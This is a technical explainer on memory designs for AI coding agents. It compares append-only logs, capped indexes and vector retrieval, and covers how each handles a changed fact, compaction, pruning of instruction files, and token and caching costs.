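# Choosing a memory design for AI agents: append-only history, capped layered memory and vector retrieval compared

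## What agent memory is and how the three designs work

Agent memory is information that a program keeps between calls to a language model and can include in later calls. An agent is a language model working in a loop. It reads a task, calls tools such as a file editor or a command line, reads the results, and continues until it finishes or stops without finishing. The program that runs the loop and the tools is called the harness, and it also stores the memory. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so anything an agent seems to remember is text that the harness saved and added to the model's input again.

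Three designs are common, and most products mix them. An append-only history keeps every record unchanged. Capped layered memory always keeps a short index with a size limit in the agent's context, along with detailed notes that the agent opens when it needs them. Vector retrieval stores many separate items and fetches the ones closest in meaning to the current request.

### Why an agent needs stored memory

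Anthropic's Messages API is stateless, so developers must send the full conversation with every call to a Claude model, according to *Using the Messages API*. A beta feature, message threads, lets the server hold the conversation. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, so it reduces some traffic within a task but doesn't keep the conversation for the following week.

A turn is one call to the model, including everything sent in it. One user request can cause dozens of turns, since every tool result goes back to the model in a new call. Models read text in tokens, each about four characters of English, and providers bill by the token. Some harnesses use this approximation to count tokens. In *Harness Engineering*, a source-code study of eleven coding agents, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) found that OpenCode has no tokenizer and divides the number of characters by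 four.

The context window is the most text a model can read in one call. A table in *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) lists windows from 2,000 tokens for the first Llama model to 200,000 for the largest listed, and some current models take a million. A session is one continuous run of an agent, and it starts with an empty window. The agent can't use what it worked out in an earlier session unless the harness supplies it.

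*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why a larger context window is of limited help. The history of a long working relationship eventually exceeds any window, and real conversations change subject, so the relevant remark ends up buried under thousands of tokens about something else. In the paper's example, a user mentions being vegetarian, spends hours on programming and then asks about dinner. The first reason matters less now that windows have grown, at least for short projects, but the second doesn't depend on window size.

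An agent with a memory system can also fail to save what it will need later. Red Hat's *From context to dreams* (2026) describes a small demonstration in which the agent OpenClaw chose a weather service for a hobby project called Beacon in one session and had to build the project in the next. With its default memory files, OpenClaw began the second session with no record of the project. The default setup could have saved the choice, but the agent had saved names and preferences and had not judged the project details worth keeping. When OpenClaw used Mem0, a memory layer that extracts facts after every turn, it picked up where it had stopped. This was only one task, so it can't establish which memory system is better overall.

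Prompt caching is a discount on input tokens when a call begins with the same text as a recent one. Because the match has to start from the first token, a harness that edits memory text near the top of the prompt loses the discount on everything below the edit. Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, avoids this by freezing a snapshot of its memory files when a session starts. Barbaste and colleagues found that later writes reach the disk but not the running session's prompt.

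### The stored record and the text the model reads

People use "memory" for two things that are worth keeping apart: what the harness has on disk, and what the model reads in a given turn. Write $R_t$ for the stored record at turn $t$, $q_t$ for the current request, and $V$ for the rule that picks text from the record. Then

$$\text{input}_t = \text{instructions} + V(R_t, q_t) + q_t .$$

"Append-only" describes $R$ because the next record is the old one plus something new. Vector retrieval describes $V$ because it selects by similarity to $q_t$. Capped layered memory constrains both. The agent may rewrite $R$, and the part of $V$ that loads every time has a maximum size. The three designs are not strictly alternatives, since a harness can append to its log indefinitely and still send the model only five lines of it.

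Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents for *Inside the Scaffold* and found that SWE-agent, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI keep the raw history and build filtered views of it for the model. OpenHands goes furthest in this direction. It stores events that never change, and when the history grows too long, it inserts a marker that makes the harness show a summary in place of the older events. Replacing a long history with a summary is called compaction. OpenHands keeps the full record after compaction, while Aider, another of the 13, overwrites the older messages with the summary. mini-swe-agent sends the whole history unchanged and crashes when the context window overflows.

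What $V$ returns therefore determines a design's token cost, and $R$ determines its safety, meaning whether anyone can later reconstruct what the agent once knew.

### One fact, three designs

Take a coding agent that works on a company's software. On day 1 a developer tells it that the database db-2 is for tests and that anyone may reset it. On day 30 db-2 becomes the production database, and a developer mentions this to the agent in passing. On day 31, in a new session, someone asks the agent to clean up the test data.

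Without the remark on day 30, any memory design would contain only the statement from day 1, not the new fact. The walk-through below assumes that someone tells the agent.

#### Append-only history

Writing to an append-only history is simple because the software doesn't have to decide what is important. Anthropic's *Work with sessions* defines a session, for its agent software, as the accumulated conversation history: the prompt, every tool call, every tool result and every response. The software writes this history to disk automatically. The remark about db-2 on day 1 becomes one record among hundreds. When the correction comes on day 30, it is added much further down, and the first record stays unchanged.

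What the model reads on day 31 depends on how the harness uses the log. If the user resumes the old conversation and it still fits, the model reads both remarks in order and has to infer that the second cancels the first. If the harness has compacted the history, the model reads a summary, which may include both remarks, only the later one, or neither. If the user opens a new session, the model reads nothing from the log unless something searches it. Hermes can search a full-text index of past sessions without using a model for the lookup. A search for "db-2" could find both remarks, since both contain the name.

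An append-only log may still be deleted eventually. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, continuously saves each session to a local transcript file so the user can resume the session later. The harness discards nothing from the log during a retention period, but it deletes old transcripts afterward, so the file from day 1 may no longer exist.

#### Capped layered memory

In this design the agent writes selected notes and keeps an index of them. Claude Code is the best-documented case. Anthropic describes a memory directory for each project, containing an index called MEMORY.md and one topic file per memory. The agent records four kinds of notes: facts about the user, corrections it has received, project details it cannot get from the code or its version history, and pointers to outside resources. The status of db-2 would count as a project detail, unless a configuration file already states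 it.

On day 1, the agent might write a topic file saying that db-2 is the test database and may be reset, and add a line such as "db-2: test database, see databases.md" to the index. If the file has the usual header, Claude Code stamps it with the time of writing. On day 30, the agent should rewrite the statement in the file and correct the index line. It can miss either edit. It might correct the file but not the index, or create a second note about production and leave the first unchanged. If it makes both edits, the old statement is gone from the memory, which is what the agent needs on day 31. But a reviewer will find it harder to learn what the memory contained on day 20, unless the files are under version control.

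On day 31 the harness loads up to 200 lines of the index into the new session, but none of the topic files. The agent sees the line about db-2 and can choose to open the note with its ordinary file tools. It has little reason to do so if the index line already seems to answer the question, so the wording of that line can affect what the agent does to the database. If the main agent hands the cleanup to a sub-agent, a second agent started for one part of the job, the sub-agent does not normally receive the main conversation's memory.

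Claude Code also has CLAUDE.md files, which people write. The harness loads each one in full at the start, and the index limit does not apply to them. A developer could use one to tell the agent never to touch db-2, but Anthropic warns that Claude treats both kinds of memory as context and that neither enforces anything.

#### Vector retrieval

Vector retrieval adds steps to both writing and reading memory. Mem0 is a convenient example because its documentation describes each step and it is available as open-source software and as a managed service.

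The first step is extraction. After an exchange, the application passes the messages to the memory layer, and a language model picks out statements likely to be useful again. From the conversation on day 1, it might keep "db-2 is the test database and may be reset" and drop the rest. By default, Mem0 stores these statements instead of the transcript. Before saving, it looks up related memories to avoid storing the same fact twice.

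The next step is to create an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Embeddings are made so that texts with related meanings get lists that lie close together. The two current models in OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* produce lists of 1,536 and 3,072 numbers by default. The memory layer then stores the result. Mem0, for example, puts the statement and its metadata (user, project, date) in an ordinary database and the list of numbers in a vector database, which is built for fast comparison.

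Reading starts on day 31, before the model sees anything. The application embeds the request, "clean up the test data", with the same embedding model, and compares the result with every stored item in scope. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For a request vector $q$ and a memory vector $m$, each with $n$ numbers,

$$\cos(q,m)=\frac{q\cdot m}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert m\rVert}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i m_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i^2}} .$$

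The value is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. OpenAI scales its embeddings to length 1, so for them the denominator is 1 and the value is just the sum of products. The system sorts the items by score and returns the top $k$, which is called top-$k$ search. Mem0 returns up to ten items by default and drops any whose relevance score is below 0.1. The application then pastes the results it selects into the prompt.

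A made-up example with two-number vectors shows how retrieval can miss the update about db-2. The request is (0.6, 0.8), the memory from day 1 is (0.8, 0.6), and the memory from day 30, "db-2 is now the production database", is (1, 0). All have length 1. The older memory scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 and the newer one 0.6. With $k = 1$ the model would read only that db-2 is for tests. With $k = 2$ it would read both statements. Real scores depend on the embedding model and the wording, but this order is plausible because the request and the outdated memory are both about test data. Cosine similarity measures how related two texts are and doesn't account for time or truth.

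Both statements are in the store because Mem0's automatic extraction is now append-only. In the version that Chhikara and colleagues described in 2025, a model compared each new fact with the ten most similar memories and chose whether to add, update, delete or do nothing. On day 30, that model could have deleted the old statement about db-2 if it had recognised the contradiction. The current release replaces this step with a single model call that only adds. When a fact changes, the old version stays in the store until the application explicitly updates or deletes it.

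Mem0 reports that the new release raised its score on LoCoMo, a test of questions about long conversations, from 71.4 to 91.6 and roughly halved extraction time. The same release rebuilt the search, so the gain cannot be credited to adding memories without deleting any. Search now combines similarity of meaning, matching keywords, and shared names of people or things. Keywords and names can only raise the ranking of memories that the similarity search has already found, so an exact match on "db-2" cannot bring in a memory that the similarity search missed.

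### Where the designs came from

The combinations are as old as the designs. *Generative Agents* (2023) placed 25 simulated characters in a small game town and gave each a "memory stream", a full record of everything it perceived, with timestamps. The authors had two reasons for not sending it all to the model: it did not fit, and they expected a full stream to distract the model even if it did. They ranked the memories instead, by

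$$\text{score}=\alpha_{\text{rec}}\cdot\text{recency}+\alpha_{\text{imp}}\cdot\text{importance}+\alpha_{\text{rel}}\cdot\text{relevance},$$

with each term scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and all three weights set to 1. Relevance is the cosine similarity from above. Importance is a number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when it stores the memory. This is an append-only history read through vector retrieval, and *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most retrieval-based memories still use the scoring scheme.

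The recency term is multiplied by 0.995 for each hour since the system last retrieved the memory, regardless of when the memory was written. As the db-2 example shows, an outdated fact can therefore keep a high recency score because the agent keeps looking it up. Before scaling, a memory that was last retrieved 30 days ago has a recency of about 0.03, compared with 0.89 if the agent retrieved it yesterday.

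Six months later, Packer and colleagues based MemGPT's layered memory on operating systems, which move data between fast memory and disk. The model's context window held a fixed-size block of key facts, which the model edited itself, and a queue of recent messages that began with a running summary of older ones. A database of all past messages and an archive for longer documents sat outside the window. When the prompt reached about 70% of the window, the system warned the model to save what mattered. When the window was full, the system moved the older messages out and summarised them. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that the archive was indexed by vectors, so MemGPT already combined all three designs.

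Packer and colleagues tested MemGPT on questions about five earlier chat sessions. GPT-4 alone answered 32.1% correctly, and GPT-4 with MemGPT answered 92.5%. GPT-4 alone had a summary of those sessions that had lost details, while GPT-4 with MemGPT could search a complete log. The survey describes a drawback of this design, which it calls "memory blindness": an agent that archives too aggressively has no indication that a fact exists, so it never searches for it.

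Interest in plain files as memory grew later, partly because of an accident. On March 30, 2026, Anthropic published a version of Claude Code with a file that let outsiders reconstruct its source code, which ran to more than 512,000 lines. According to *Inside Claude Code*, readers found a three-tier memory: an index that always loads, notes that load when needed, and transcripts that the agent can search but does not load. The article overstates the benefit when it credits this structure with resolving every conflict between the agent's memory and the actual state of a file. An index entry points to a note but does not check it, and Anthropic's documentation offers only the time a fact was written as a guide to how current it is.

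### What current coding agents use

The two source-code studies show how much agents mix the three designs. Rombaut studied 13 open-source agents, many of which exist mainly to run benchmarks. Barbaste and colleagues studied July 2026 releases, including the main commercial products, and read Claude Code from a circulated copy of its source. The table covers the agents whose memory the studies describe most clearly. Its entry for Claude Code follows Anthropic's documentation.

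| Agent | What survives a session | Nearest design | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, AutoCodeRover, DARS-Agent, mini-swe-agent | Nothing that a later run reads | None | Rombaut |
| Pi | Only the session itself, as an append-only tree of records | Append-only history | Barbaste and colleagues |
| OpenCode | All messages and tool outputs, in a database | Append-only history | Rombaut |
| Cline | Rule files that the model writes | Files, with no index | Rombaut |
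| Claude Code | Index and notes; transcripts for a limited time | Capped layered memory, with a history beside it | Anthropic |
| Hermes | Two files capped at 2,200 and 1,375 characters; searchable past sessions | Capped files, with a history beside them | Barbaste and colleagues |
| Gemini CLI | Instruction file, private index, and proposed memories awaiting the user's approval | Layered files | Barbaste and colleagues |
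| Codex CLI | Session logs, and files that a sub-agent distils from them | Append-only history feeding files | Barbaste and colleagues |
| OpenClaw | Transcripts and Markdown notes, with optional vector search over the notes | Files and history, with retrieval as an extra | Red Hat |
| Prometheus | Knowledge graph, semantic memory service and checkpoints | Closest to retrieval | Rombaut |

Most agents with no memory were built for benchmarks, where each task stands alone and knowledge from an earlier one would distort the results. Rombaut lists OpenHands as having no persistent memory, but Barbaste and colleagues found an instruction in its prompt to save durable facts to a file named AGENTS.md. The second study examined a newer, rebuilt version, which probably explains the difference. Gemini CLI had a tool for saving memories when Rombaut described it, but the tool was gone by July. Anyone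 reviewing one of these products should check which release a description refers to.

None of the eleven agents in the July study uses embeddings as its main form of memory. They rely on files, and any that search use word search. This makes sense for code, where an agent can look for an exact name such as "db-2" rather than something similar. The count shows what builders chose, but neither study measured whether agents with one kind of memory do better work than agents with another.

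Coding agents can also use vector search, mostly as an addition to their existing memory. Claude-Mem, which *MemDev-Bench* (2026) describes, attaches to Claude Code and turns its file reads, edits and test runs into short observations. At the start of a session it supplies a chronological overview of recent observations, and the agent can search the rest by similarity if the user has turned that on. A project with Claude-Mem installed therefore has Claude Code's transcripts, Claude Code's index and notes, and a vector store. AAIF's *Agent memory*, an overview of memory patterns, presents such combinations as normal, with little reason to force every need into a single mechanism. However, the correction on day 30 then has to be made in several places. The agent may rewrite its note about db-2 while an observation from day 1 stays in the add-on's database, where the next search could return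 it.

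## Keeping memory within a size limit

An agent's memory grows each day it works, but the amount of text a model can read in one call stays the same. An append-only history fills the context window until the harness replaces part of it with a summary. When a capped index grows past its cap, the extra lines don't load. A vector store never fills the window, because each search fetches the same number of items, but as the store grows, other items are more likely to displace the useful one from the results.

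### Compaction of an append-only history

Each turn adds a message, a reply or a tool result to the conversation that the model reads. When the conversation passes a certain share of the context window, the harness compacts it. The log on disk is rarely a problem, since text takes up little storage.

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Milestone*, a benchmark of long-running software work, recorded how four agents did this in versions from early 2026.

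| Agent | Context window (tokens) | Compaction starts at | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.1.50 | 200,000 | About 80%, or 160,000 | A summary that keeps key context |
| Codex CLI 0.105.0 | 272,000 | About 90%, or 245,000 | A summary and recent messages |
| Gemini CLI 0.29.5 | 1,000,000 | About 50% | A structured record of the goal, key knowledge, state of the files and current plan |
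| OpenHands 1.2.1 | Depends on the model | 500,000 with Gemini models, 160,000 with others | The first four events and a summary |

These figures go out of date quickly. According to Anthropic, the trigger in current versions of Claude Code depends on the model and configuration, and users can set an earlier one with /autocompact. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists a similar setting for Codex, which otherwise uses the model's default. *Codex CLI Context Compaction* (2026), a third-party guide, adds that the Codex code caps the limit at 90% of the window, so users can't delay compaction beyond that point.

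A larger window delays compaction, but Anthropic points out that after the point where a 200,000-token window would have compacted, every further message carries the whole conversation and so uses more of the user's allowance. Many sessions don't get that far. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, examined two public collections of real agent sessions, which averaged 99,000 and 140,000 tokens. Both averages are below the 160,000 tokens in the table.

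Codex and Claude Code keep different information when they shorten a conversation. According to *Codex CLI Context Compaction*, Codex keeps the new summary and up to 20,000 tokens of the user's most recent messages. It discards its own earlier replies, tool results, the contents of files it has read and any older summary. Codex keeps the newest messages first, so if a developer made both remarks about db-2 in one long conversation, it can't keep the day 1 remark word for word without also keeping the day 30 correction. But if the agent learned of the change from a configuration file, the correction survives only if the summary includes it.

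After summarising the conversation, Claude Code rereads up to five of the files it has worked with, choosing the most recently modified. If a file is over 5,000 tokens, it restores only the path, according to Anthropic. It also reloads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk. It reloads rules for particular folders or file types only when it next uses a matching file, and it may lose instructions given only in conversation. A rule never to reset db-2 therefore belongs in the main CLAUDE.md.

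Losses build up when a job goes through several compactions. A detail passed on only through summaries reaches the fifth one only if all five include it. If each summary has an assumed 0.9 probability of keeping it, the chance is $0.9^5$, or about 59%. An append-only log still has the original, but the agent has to know there is something to search for.

Agents would never have needed much of what compaction removes. In benchmark runs, Park and colleagues found that agents later used only 27% of the text their tools returned, counting a line as used if the agent referred to a value in it. But it is hard to predict which text an agent will need. One of their techniques replaced completed stretches of work with short summary blocks, cutting the tokens by 91% on average each time it ran. On coding tasks, a small model then made 9% more tool calls because it had to retrieve information that the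 technique had dropped. An agent can reread a file if its contents are dropped, but it can recover a developer's passing remark only if it has access to the log.

### Claude Code's capped index

Claude Code loads the first 200 lines of its index, MEMORY.md, or the first 25 KB, whichever comes first. An agent whose lines average more than about 125 characters reaches the 25 KB limit first. A full index takes up roughly 6,000 tokens, or 3% of a 200,000-token context window. The topic files don't count towards the limit because the agent opens them only when it needs them.

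As Anthropic describes, the harness measures the index after each write. When the index nears a limit, the agent gets a reminder to shorten it by keeping each entry to one line, putting details in topic files, and combining or removing outdated entries. A write that takes the index over a limit still succeeds, but the harness returns an error with an instruction to rewrite the index. If the agent ignores the error, the extra text stays on disk but is absent from the next session.

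The cut always removes lines from the end of the file, however recent or important they are. Suppose the index already has 200 lines when the developer mentions on day 30 that db-2 is now the production database. If the agent corrects the existing line, the index stays at 200 lines and the correction loads on day 31. If the agent adds the correction at the bottom, it becomes line 201, and the next session loads only the outdated statement. The problem is easy to miss on day 30 because the agent still has the remark in its context and anyone who opens the file sees both lines. A new topic file about production would also preserve the correction, but without a pointer in the loaded index, the agent would have to search the directory to find it.

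Other files in the same product behave differently when they grow too large, as Anthropic documents.

| File | Limit | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| MEMORY.md | 200 lines or 25 KB | Only the part within the limit loads |
| CLAUDE.md that loads at the start | 4 MiB; Anthropic advises under 200 lines | Claude Code skips the whole file |
| CLAUDE.md in a subfolder, or a rule for certain files | 40,000 characters with a 200,000-token window; 150,000 or 200,000 with a million-token window, depending on the model | The start loads, with a note telling the agent to read the rest |

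Claude Code exempts the memory directory from the cleanup that deletes old transcripts, so topic files accumulate until the user or the agent deletes some.

Claude Code also limits growth with an admission rule for what the agent should save. The agent skips anything it can derive from the code, such as architecture, file paths and debugging fixes, and anything already in a CLAUDE.md file. It saves other information only if it expects to need it in a future conversation. Park and colleagues captured the more detailed instructions that Claude Code 2.1.309 sends to the model. Under these instructions, each file holds one fact. Before saving, the agent should look for a file that already covers the subject and update it, and it should delete wrong memories. If a user asks it to remember something that the repository already records, it should ask what was not obvious about it and save that.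 For corrections and project details, it should also record the reason. The harness enforces only the size limits, so the rest depends on the model following its instructions.

Leaving out what the code already shows saves space and avoids copies that become wrong when the code changes, but the agent then has to work out the same things again. In tests on a large collection of documents, Park and colleagues found that 42% of directory listings repeated one that another session had already made. They used a program to generate an index of the files, which it can rebuild whenever the files change. With the index, agents found the files they needed in 5.6 turns instead of 8.1. Where rediscovery takes up many turns, a generated index is better than having the agent memorise the directory layout, because a program can keep the index current.

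### Crowding in a vector store

A vector store doesn't overflow in the same way. If a search returns ten memories of 50 tokens each, the model reads 500 tokens whether the store holds a hundred items or a hundred thousand. But a larger store has more items that could take one of those ten places.

A simple calculation shows the effect. Suppose that for a given request, each of the $N$ other memories has a small probability $p$ of scoring higher than the one the agent needs, independently of the rest. On average $\lambda = Np$ memories then rank above it. The needed memory is among the top $k$ if fewer than $k$ others beat it, which has a probability of approximately

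$$P(\text{found})\approx\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^{i}}{i!}.$$

With $p$ = 0.001 and $k$ = 10, the results are as follows.

| Other memories in the store | Average number that rank higher | Chance that the search returns the needed one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | Almost 100% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 97% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 46% |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.5% |

The value of $p$ is invented, and memories in a real store aren't independent. They cluster by subject, so in a search about db-2 the right memory competes mainly with other memories about databases, and a thousand notes on office lunches would do little harm. The decline may therefore be more gradual, or start earlier for a subject that comes up often. This failure is also harder to notice than an overfull index, because every write succeeds and every search returns ten results, even if the right one isn't among them.

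Repeated changes to one fact add to the crowding. Mem0's automatic extraction only adds memories, so ten successive statements about db-2's status could take all ten places. A minimum relevance score doesn't help, because the outdated statements are relevant too.

Fetching more items helps for a while. In the example with 10,000 memories, raising $k$ from 10 to 20 increases the chance of retrieving the needed memory from 46% to more than 99%, but it doubles the retrieved text the model reads. Searching within a single project adds no tokens. If the 10,000 memories are split equally among ten projects, each search covers about 1,000 memories, and the needed one is almost certain to appear. This works only if the application labelled each memory with the right project when saving it.

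### Why instruction files keep growing

All three designs eventually depend on someone deleting things, and evidence from software projects suggests people seldom do. In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) tracked individual instructions, each a single command such as to run the tests before committing, through the version histories of CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and similar files in 1,867 public repositories. The study covers 247,694 instruction lifetimes, each measured from the commit (a saved change to the project) that added the instruction to the commit that removed it, or to the end of the file's history if no one removed it.

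The average file more than tripled in size, with 226% more instructions at its peak than in its first version. But the median file grew only about 1.2-fold, and 27% of the repositories with more than one version lost instructions. At the end of its history, the median file held 39 instructions, and the largest tenth of files each held 131 or more.

People usually removed instructions in bulk rather than judging them one at a time. Rewrites, meaning commits that removed at least three quarters of a file's instructions, accounted for 67.2% of removals. In the 52 files that Chakrabarti compared before and after their first rewrite, the median file shrank by 73% and then grew by 4.8% per commit, compared with 2.8% before. Some of the new growth repaired damage, since rewrites had removed 60% of the instructions that people later added back.

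Chakrabarti's explanation is that anyone can add an instruction, but deleting it safely requires knowing why it is there. If $a$ is the instruction's age, counted in commits to the file, the chance that someone deletes it at that age is

$$h(a)\approx e^{-ba}\,s(a).$$

The term $e^{-ba}$ is the chance that the maintainer can still recover the reason for an instruction, which falls as the instruction ages, and $s(a)$ is the chance that the file no longer needs it. A careful maintainer deletes an instruction only when both conditions hold. In the fitted model, $b$ is 0.222 and $s$ is about 0.072 at every age, so the chance of deletion is 5.8% one commit after the instruction arrives, 3.0% after four commits and below 0.1% after twenty. The model estimates that 74.5% of instructions would never be deleted individually, so with steady additions the file would grow without limit.

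People deleted old instructions less often than new ones, which contradicts the most obvious alternative explanation, that instructions mainly become outdated. They also deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, as one would expect if people remember why they wrote an instruction. This evidence is observational, though, and the old instructions may be the useful ones left after the poor ones were deleted. Chakrabarti found that this explanation fitted the data worse, but the test assumes a particular mathematical form for how instructions differ.

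Controlled tests give better evidence that recording reasons helps with pruning. Chakrabarti took instructions from IFEval, a benchmark whose requirements a program can check, and hid them. A model acting as maintainer had to reconstruct them over many rounds from vague complaints, such as that the word count was off. In one condition, it could attach a comment to each instruction, recording the failure that prompted it and what had happened since. Later maintainers read the comments, but the model that carried out the task didn't. After 51 rounds, prompts without comments had 211.3% more instructions than the original, and prompts with comments had 1.4% more. Both kinds of prompt met 44.0% of the hidden requirements.

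The comments had to contain the right reasons. In a shorter test, maintainers who read comments from unrelated tasks also kept their prompts small, but the share of requirements those prompts met was 5.1 percentage points lower. More capable models didn't prevent prompt growth. Without comments, Claude Haiku 4.5's prompts ended 68% larger than the original, and those of the much stronger Claude Opus 5 ended 572% larger.

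These were small tasks that needed only two or three instructions, and the original instructions met 85.6% of the requirements, far more than any maintainer achieved. A more realistic test used 11 real instruction files, which averaged 111 instructions. Language-model judges found that agents using these files met 42.1% of the requirements. The projects' own rewrites had cut the average to 27 instructions and the score to 37.5%. An agent that received reasons reconstructed from the version history cut the average only to 92 instructions, but the score rose to 44.2%. The test covered a single round of pruning, so it doesn't show whether the files would stay smaller.

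Chakrabarti studied instruction files, most of which have no hard cap, so applying the results to a capped index such as MEMORY.md is an inference. A cap forces the deletions that people in the study put off. Claude Code's error message also includes an instruction to rewrite the index, which could lead to the kind of wholesale cut that removed instructions people later restored. But a bad cut does less harm in an index because the deleted line only points to a note, which survives. Facts are also easier to prune than instructions, because an agent can look up whether db-2 is still the test database but not whether a code style rule is still needed.

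### Setting a cap and pruning

A builder can apply these findings in the following order.

1. Set the cap according to how much text every session can afford to read. Claude Code's index, at about 3% of a 200,000-token window, is a reasonable reference point. Limit characters or tokens as well as lines, since one line can be any length.

2. Measure the memory after every write, and return an error while the agent still has the new fact in its context. To test the limit, put one recognisable entry on the last permitted line and another just past it, start a new session, and see which entry the agent has.

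3. Tell the agent to correct existing lines instead of adding new ones at the bottom. Put entries whose absence could cause damage, such as the status of db-2, near the top.

4. Keep out anything the agent can quickly read from the code. If it spends many turns finding the same files in every session, generate a file index with a program.

5. Save the reason with each entry. For db-2, "production since day 30, when the team moved customer data there" tells a later reader what to check before deleting the line. A capped index has little room for this, so the reason can go in the topic file.

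6. Prune duplicates and replaced facts first, then anything the repository already records, then notes on finished work. Claude Code's /doctor command takes a similar approach to CLAUDE.md, according to Anthropic. It proposes cutting directory layouts, dependency lists and architecture overviews, and it keeps pitfalls, reasons and unusual conventions. Age alone is a poor reason to delete an entry, since an old warning may still be the only record of a real danger.

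7. Delete a few entries at a time and keep the earlier version. Chakrabarti recommends having a person involved in deletions and excluding safety-relevant instructions from automatic pruning.

8. In a long conversation, compact at a natural break and tell the agent what the summary must keep. Claude Code's /compact command accepts such instructions. Anything the agent must not lose should also be in a file that the harness reloads.

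9. For a vector store, write a few dozen requests for which the right memory is known, and rerun them as the store grows. When the right memories start to drop out of the results, remove duplicates and narrow the search to one project or user before fetching more items.

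## Working out the token cost per turn

The price of memory depends on how much text the model reads, how often the harness sends it, and whether the provider still has it cached. Park and colleagues write the cost of one call as

$$C = p_{\text{read}}\,n_{\text{read}} + p_{\text{write}}\,n_{\text{write}} + p_{\text{new}}\,n_{\text{new}} + p_{\text{out}}\,n_{\text{out}},$$

where each $n$ is a number of tokens and each $p$ a price per token. Cached reads are text that the provider processed recently and kept. Cache writes are text that it processes now and stores for reuse, new input is text that it processes without storing, and output is what the model generates. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists $0.20 per million tokens for cached reads, $5 for cache writes, $4 for new input and $20 for output.

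Cached reads are the cheapest of the four per token, but in long sessions they make up most of the bill. Park and colleagues found that in real and benchmark sessions they made up as much as 73% of the total cost, because every call reads the whole context again. If a cached token costs a tenth as much as a new input token, one file search in a 100,000-token session costs as much as 10,000 tokens of new text, even if the search returns a single line.

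### Why total input grows with the square of the turns

Suppose each turn adds $a$ tokens to a conversation, counting the user's message, the tool results and the model's reply. The first call sends $a$ tokens of conversation, the next $2a$, and the call at turn $T$ sends $Ta$. With a fixed prompt of $F$ tokens, which holds the instructions and tool definitions, the total over $T$ turns is

$$\text{total input} = TF + a\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}.$$

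Total input tokens from the fixed prompt grow in proportion to the number of turns, and those from the history grow with the square of that number. Doubling the length of a long session therefore roughly quadruples its total input.

Caching changes the price of most of those tokens but not their number. If every call finds the previous one in the cache, the provider writes each token once and reads it at a discount on every later turn:

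$$\text{input cost} = p_{\text{write}}\,(F + aT) + p_{\text{read}}\left[(T-1)F + a\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}\right].$$

The cost still grows with the square of the number of turns, but the squared term is multiplied by a lower price. The table applies both formulas to Claude Opus 5.5 with a fixed prompt of 12,800 tokens, the size Park and colleagues measured for Claude Code. It assumes each turn adds 1,000 tokens, while the sessions they studied added about 1,200 to 1,600.

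| Turns | Input tokens sent | Input cost without caching | Input cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.9 million | $7.66 | $0.68 |
| 100 | 6.3 million | $25.32 | $1.81 |
| 200 | 22.7 million | $90.64 | $5.55 |
| 400 | 85.3 million | $341.28 | $19.05 |

Caching cuts the cost by more than 90% in every row, but going from 200 turns to 400 still multiplies the cached cost by 3.4.

Compaction interrupts this growth. If it removes $\Delta$ tokens and leaves $L$, with $N$ turns still to come, it saves $p_{\text{read}}N\Delta$ in later reads. The costs are generating the summary, writing the $L$ remaining tokens to the cache, and any turns the agent spends recovering something the summary lost. For example, compacting an Opus 5.5 session from 160,000 tokens to 20,000 with a 3,000-token summary costs about $0.19 and saves $0.028 per turn, so it pays for itself after seven turns if the agent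 doesn't have to look anything up again.

### Cache discounts and expiry times

Cached text expires. The table gives current rates as multiples of the ordinary input price, from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Models | Cached read | Cache write |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable and Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 | 0.025 | 1.25 for 5 minutes, 2 for an hour |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0.05 | 1.25 for 5 minutes, 2 for an hour |
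| Other Claude models | 0.1 | 1.25 for 5 minutes, 2 for an hour |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra | 0.05 | 1.25 for 30 minutes, 2.5 for 12 hours |
| Most other OpenAI models from GPT-5.6 on | 0.1 | 1.25 for 30 minutes, 2.5 for 12 hours |

At Anthropic, each use of the cached text resets its expiry timer at no charge, so a user who keeps working continues to get the discount. A user who returns after the cache has expired pays more than full price, because the provider has to process the whole history and cache it again. With a history of 101,600 tokens on Opus 5.5, cache reads cost $0.02 per turn before the cache expires. The first turn after it expires costs $0.51, or 25 times as much.

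How long the user can pause before the cache expires depends on the product and the billing. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*, the main conversation's cache lasts an hour by default for subscribers within their plan's limits, and five minutes for customers who pay by API key or through a cloud provider. Sub-agents' caches last five minutes in both cases. The time runs from the start of a request, so if the model takes four minutes to answer, a user with a five-minute cache has about one minute to reply.

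Longer cache lifetimes help people who take short breaks. On Claude models, the one-hour rate is cheaper after a single gap of more than five minutes, since one write at 2 plus a cheap read costs less than two writes at 1.25. OpenAI's 12-hour rate becomes cheaper only after two gaps. Reading the cached text doesn't extend the 12 hours, so someone who opens the same conversation every morning can pay the write price each day. For this user, caching lowers the cost of every question after the first each day.

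Compacting also makes sense when the cache is cold. In the 160,000-token example, continuing with the full history after a break costs $0.80 for the cache write alone. Summarising the history instead costs about the same and makes every later turn cheaper, because the model reads the full history once at the ordinary price and the harness caches only the summary.

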